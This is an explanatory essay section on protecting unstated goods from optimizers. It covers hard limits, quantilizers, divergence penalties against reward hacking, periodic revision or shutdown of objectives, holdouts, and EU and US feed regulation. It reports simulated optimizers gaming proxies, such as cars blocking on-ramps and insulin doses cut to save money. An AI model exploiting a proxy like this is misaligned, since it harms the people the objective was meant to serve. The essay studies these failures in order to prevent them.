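When the clinic has finished its list and switches to the new software, the owner of each good marked "keep" has to protect it from a program that reorders calls all day. If the good can be measured, such as whether callers with long calls get a turn, the owner can limit what the program may do. Goods nobody listed need other protection, such as keeping the new system's behaviour close to the old one's.

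### Limits and weights

A designer can protect a good by giving it a weight in the objective or by setting a limit that the optimizer may not break. If the good only has a weight, the optimizer gives it up whenever doing so gains more elsewhere. Suppose a bus planner's objective awards 100 points for each bus saved and deducts one point for every minute by which a gap between runs falls below 10 minutes. The optimizer can save one bus by cutting 12 gaps from 10 minutes to 2. This plan gains 100 points and loses 96, so the optimizer chooses it. A minimum gap of 10 minutes would rule out the plan however many buses it saved.

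Giving a patient's waiting time a larger fixed weight also doesn't move him up the line as he waits. Suppose the clinic's software counts each minute of waiting as four for a patient with a ten-minute call and as one for a patient with a two-minute call. Taking the two-minute call first adds 2 minutes to the first patient's wait, which count as 8, while taking his call first adds 10 to the quick caller's. The software therefore puts every new quick caller ahead of him, however long he has already waited. If each of his minutes counts as six, his 2 extra minutes count as 12, which is more than 10, so he goes ahead of every quick caller, including people who rang long before he did.

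The clinic could do this with a limit. The software would put short calls first until somebody has waited 15 minutes, then take that person next. Some people would still wait longer, because the receptionist has to finish her current call and several callers may reach the limit at about the same time. If the software takes those callers in order of arrival, the clinic returns to its old rule on the busiest mornings, when the patient with the long call most needs it.

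Limits also have drawbacks. An optimizer tends to use everything a limit allows, so a planner who sets a minimum gap of 5 minutes should expect many gaps of exactly 5 minutes. If the limits are too strict, no plan will satisfy them all, and somebody has to decide which to relax. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that limits merely replace the problem of writing a good objective with that of specifying the right limits.

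In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The designers want shorter journeys, so they tell the cars to maximize average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. A maximum wait on the ramps would prevent this, but a designer would first have to imagine the blocking, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good.

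### Choosing at random from the old system's better options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to guard against harms that nobody has imagined. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts with the actions the old system might take and how often it would take each one. It ranks these actions by the objective, keeps the best fraction, q, and picks one of them at random, with the same relative odds as before.

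Suppose a hospital has 1,000 rotas that its staff drew up by hand. Two of them, or 0.2 percent, are dangerous for a reason nobody recorded. With q at 0.1, the software picks at random from the 100 rotas that score best. At worst, both dangerous rotas are among those 100, and the chance of picking one is 2 percent. An ordinary optimizer would always pick the rota with the highest score, which might be a dangerous one.

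The same reasoning works for any q. Keeping only a fraction q of the options makes each one at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times its old level, even if nobody knows what the harm is. A smaller q allows a higher score but gives less protection. With q at 0.01, the chance of a dangerous rota is at most 20 percent. With q at 0.002, the limit reaches 100 percent and gives no protection.

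A hospital could get the same protection by having its staff draw up ten rotas in the usual way and using the one that scores highest. The chance that any of the ten is dangerous is at most ten times 0.2 percent, or 2 percent again.

These limits apply to a single choice. If the hospital picks a new rota every week and each has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, it can expect about one dangerous week a year, compared with one every ten years under the old system. Sequences of choices are riskier still. A program that quantilizes three steps separately, with q at 0.1, can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times as likely. To keep the factor at ten, it would have to quantilize over whole sequences.

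Some harms also depend on how many people or programs do the same thing. One trader who sells heavily seldom causes a crash, but thousands of programs that all choose from the same top tenth of trades might.

### Penalizing departures from the old system

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the old system's behaviour, or *reference policy*, as a baseline. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with what people really want in the situations the reference policy produces. On ordinary roads, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a worse result, by the true measure, than the reference policy gave, so a disappointing new system doesn't count if it is still better than the old one.

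Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy score. The penalty grows as the new system departs from the reference policy, and it depends on a quantity called the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (new frequency ÷ old frequency − 1)

The average is taken over the situations and actions that occur under the new system. Suppose cars stand still on a ramp 1 percent of the time under the reference policy, and the new system changes that share but leaves the relative frequency of everything else unchanged. If the share rises to 2 percent, χ² is about 0.01. If it rises to 50 percent, χ² is about 24.

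Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true measure under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. When r is 0.8, the change from 1 to 2 percent is certain to be an improvement if the proxy rises by more than 0.06 standard deviations. For the change to 50 percent, the proxy would have to rise by about 3 standard deviations to give the same certainty.

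If the new system does anything the old one never did, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Somebody also has to estimate r by measuring what people really want, at least for a while, before the old system is replaced. The clinic could do this by surveying patients while it still answers calls in order.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulations. The table shows scores on the true measure for three of them. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better. One version of the penalty compares only the actions the two systems take in each situation, while the other also compares how often each situation arises.

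| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the optimizer did much worse than the reference policy every time. The insulin simulation shows why the choice of penalty matters. The proxy prioritized saving money on insulin, so the program learned to give slightly less of it. Each dose was close to what the reference policy would have given, but the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions misses this because it doesn't measure the combined effect of many small departures.

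In the traffic and insulin simulations, the penalty on situations and actions achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true measure. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11 percent, so staying close to the old behaviour meant giving up most of the possible benefit.

The table makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because it shows the penalty strength that worked best by the true measure, and a designer who could see that measure wouldn't need a proxy. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that the penalty on situations worked well over a fairly wide range of strengths. They also tested a chatbot, where the true measure fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with one.

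Quantilizers and penalties both tend to preserve the old system's faults along with its unstated goods. If Morison's naval gunners had used either method, they would have repeated their best old shots more often, but they wouldn't have discovered how to keep a gun on target through the ship's whole roll, because none of them had ever done it.

### Revising the objective at intervals

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider for the losses in their model is to make the optimizer keep every attribute that the objective omits at its starting level. If the objective matches people's preferences over the remaining attributes, any increase in the objective is then a real improvement.

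But holding the other attributes constant may leave nothing to improve. The social media feed, for example, started at its resource limit. With diversity and community well-being fixed at 7, revenue can rise only if engagement quality falls, and the total of the two is already at its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a large and unknown set of attributes constant.

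Their other remedy is to run the optimizer briefly, check the results, and then either revise the objective or switch the optimizer off. Each new objective should include the attributes for which a small increase would currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the feed, these are revenue and engagement quality at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally and overall value is at its peak of 20, so the company should switch the optimizer off.

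Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the optimizer lowers diversity only as far as it must to raise revenue or engagement quality. Otherwise, it might sacrifice a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The optimizer must also make only small changes between reviews and must not stop people from revising its objective.

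Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model. At each review, the company picks the attribute that matters most and the one that matters least, and holds the others constant. The feed could first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, then trade well-being for engagement quality until they were 5 too. The combination requires the conditions for both remedies to hold at once.

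The people in this model know how much they value every attribute, including those they left out of the objective. The remedies therefore help with goods that are hard to write into software, but they can't reveal a good that nobody has noticed. The model also assumes that an attribute can recover as easily as it fell, which isn't true of the lists of followed accounts that ranking changed on X.

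### Staged launches, holdouts and fallbacks

An organization that doesn't know what it has overlooked can limit how many people a mistake affects by launching the optimizer in stages. Louisville's school district could have tried its new bus routes in one area before changing them all. Managers should write down in advance which results would stop the next stage, because stopping gets harder once they have announced the savings. Each stage also has to last long enough for people to adapt, or managers will miss tricks such as splitting one long call into five short ones.

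A holdout is a randomly chosen group that stays on the old rule when everyone else moves to the new one. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept about 1 percent of users on the newest-first feed. Holdouts are especially useful for protecting unstated goods, because people can look years later for a difference that nobody thought of at the launch. Suppose a company runs 100 clinics and leaves ten of them answering calls in the order they come in. If a doctor notices after two years that fewer elderly patients are calling, the company can check whether the same has happened at those ten.

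The argument about spruce would be much easier to settle if the Prussian and Saxon foresters had left a random tenth of their plots unconverted. Those plots would have had the same warmer weather, which may now be hiding the effect of poorer soil.

The clinic company should keep whole clinics on the old system, rather than individual patients, because callers on the same line affect each other's waits. Even then, the holdout only partly preserves the old conditions, because its members still deal with people who have adapted to the new system. It also raises an ethical problem, because if the new system proves much better, the company is knowingly giving some patients worse service.

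A holdout makes the old rule a better fallback because it keeps some staff in practice with it. Few organizations can return to a rule that nobody has used for years just by changing a setting. The clinic could answer calls in order one morning a month to check that the old queue still works and that patients haven't changed their habits too much. It also needs a trigger for switching back, such as any caller waiting more than 40 minutes, and a receptionist allowed to switch without asking the manager. Some fallbacks are expensive. Indiana would have had to keep paying caseworkers to stay in touch with families while a contractor handled their forms.

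### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of very large platforms and search engines a legal right to an alternative to the optimizer. These services must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that is "not based on profiling" (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Profiling means automatically using people's personal data to predict things such as their interests or behaviour. Article 27 adds that the choice must be directly and easily accessible.

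A chronological feed can be of little help if a company makes it inconvenient to use, as a Dutch lawsuit involving Meta shows. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed, but the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that it was not prominently displayed and that the apps went back to the profiled feed after a user closed them. Users who wanted the chronological feed had to select it again each time they reopened the app.

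Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta shortly before the Dutch elections of October 2025. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), Meta argued that any order should lapse after the elections and that the changes would take six to twelve months. On October 2, the Amsterdam district court ordered Meta to remember its Dutch users' choice and make the option easy to reach. Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months later, although bugs delayed them for roughly 4 percent of users.

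In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on March 10. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, which Meta would have reached in 50 days. The court doubled the maximum to €10 million. In the appeal, Meta no longer disputed that it had broken the law, but it said it would dispute this in separate proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, and that a ruling in its favour might let it restore the old design. Bits of Freedom also complained that the chronological feed lacked important functions, but the Court of Appeal didn't decide that point because the group had attached no claim to it.

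As of July 2026, Fabbri writes, the European Commission had issued no official interpretation of how easy the choice must be. In its guidelines, the EU's data protection board tells platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling (EDPB, 2025). In a complaint, a network of digital rights groups accuses YouTube of making its option counter-intuitive and hard to reach (EDRi, 2026). Official audits may miss such problems, since *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that auditors check whether the controls exist but overlook how users experience them.

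### How many people use the option

Good figures on how many Europeans turn profiling off are hard to find. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often users switch, among other things. Survey evidence suggests that about 20 percent of users would opt out of personalized recommendations, but people don't always do what they say they would in surveys.

Use seems to depend heavily on how the choice is presented. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample of active American users of X, which shows the two feeds side by side as tabs, 24 percent had chosen newest-first. Far fewer people use optional tools that they have to find and turn on. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from an institute at Georgetown University, describes internal projections in which Meta correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. A break reminder isn't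 a feed, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a right to opt out will change little for most people.

### American laws on feeds for minors

Some American states have changed the default for minors instead. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from using information about users they know are minors to build their feeds, unless a parent consents. If a parent consents, the platform must offer a time limit on that feed, set to an hour a day unless the parent changes it. From January 1, 2027, platforms must follow state regulations on determining which users are minors, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

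Meta, Google and TikTok argue that the law violates their freedom of speech because choosing what to show people is a form of expression. In September 2025, an appeals court left most of the law standing in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). On August 5, 2026, the district judge refused to block the rules on feeds because the companies had not shown that their feeds express a message. He called a personalized feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that he also refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal. In September, the companies asked the appeals court to suspend them, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

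The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, also objects that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts from other users (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*).

Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) raises a more practical objection, that the law would make it harder to move upsetting posts that don't break Meta's rules down a teenager's feed. A feed that ignores content does have this weakness, as Facebook showed when untrustworthy sources rose under newest-first ordering. But the law lets platforms consider that a user is a minor and take account of users' express requests to see less of something, so it may allow much of what Meta wants to do.

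Two more laws take effect in January 2027. California's AB 1709, signed in September 2026, limits personalized feeds and autoplay for users under 16 (The Dispute Index, *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits*, 2026). Google, Meta and TikTok have asked a federal court to block it (Lecher, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, 2026). New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which takes effect on January 25, requires a parent's consent before a platform gives anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*). It covers platforms where such feeds account for at least 20 percent of users' activity (Crowell & Moring, *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features*, 2026).

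These laws will probably move more people off personalized ranking than Europe's option does, because most users keep the default. But neither Article 38 nor SB 976 requires newest-first order. A platform could apparently comply by showing everyone the posts with the most replies, since that ranking uses no information about the reader. This would give users more privacy but leave writers with just as much reason to provoke replies.
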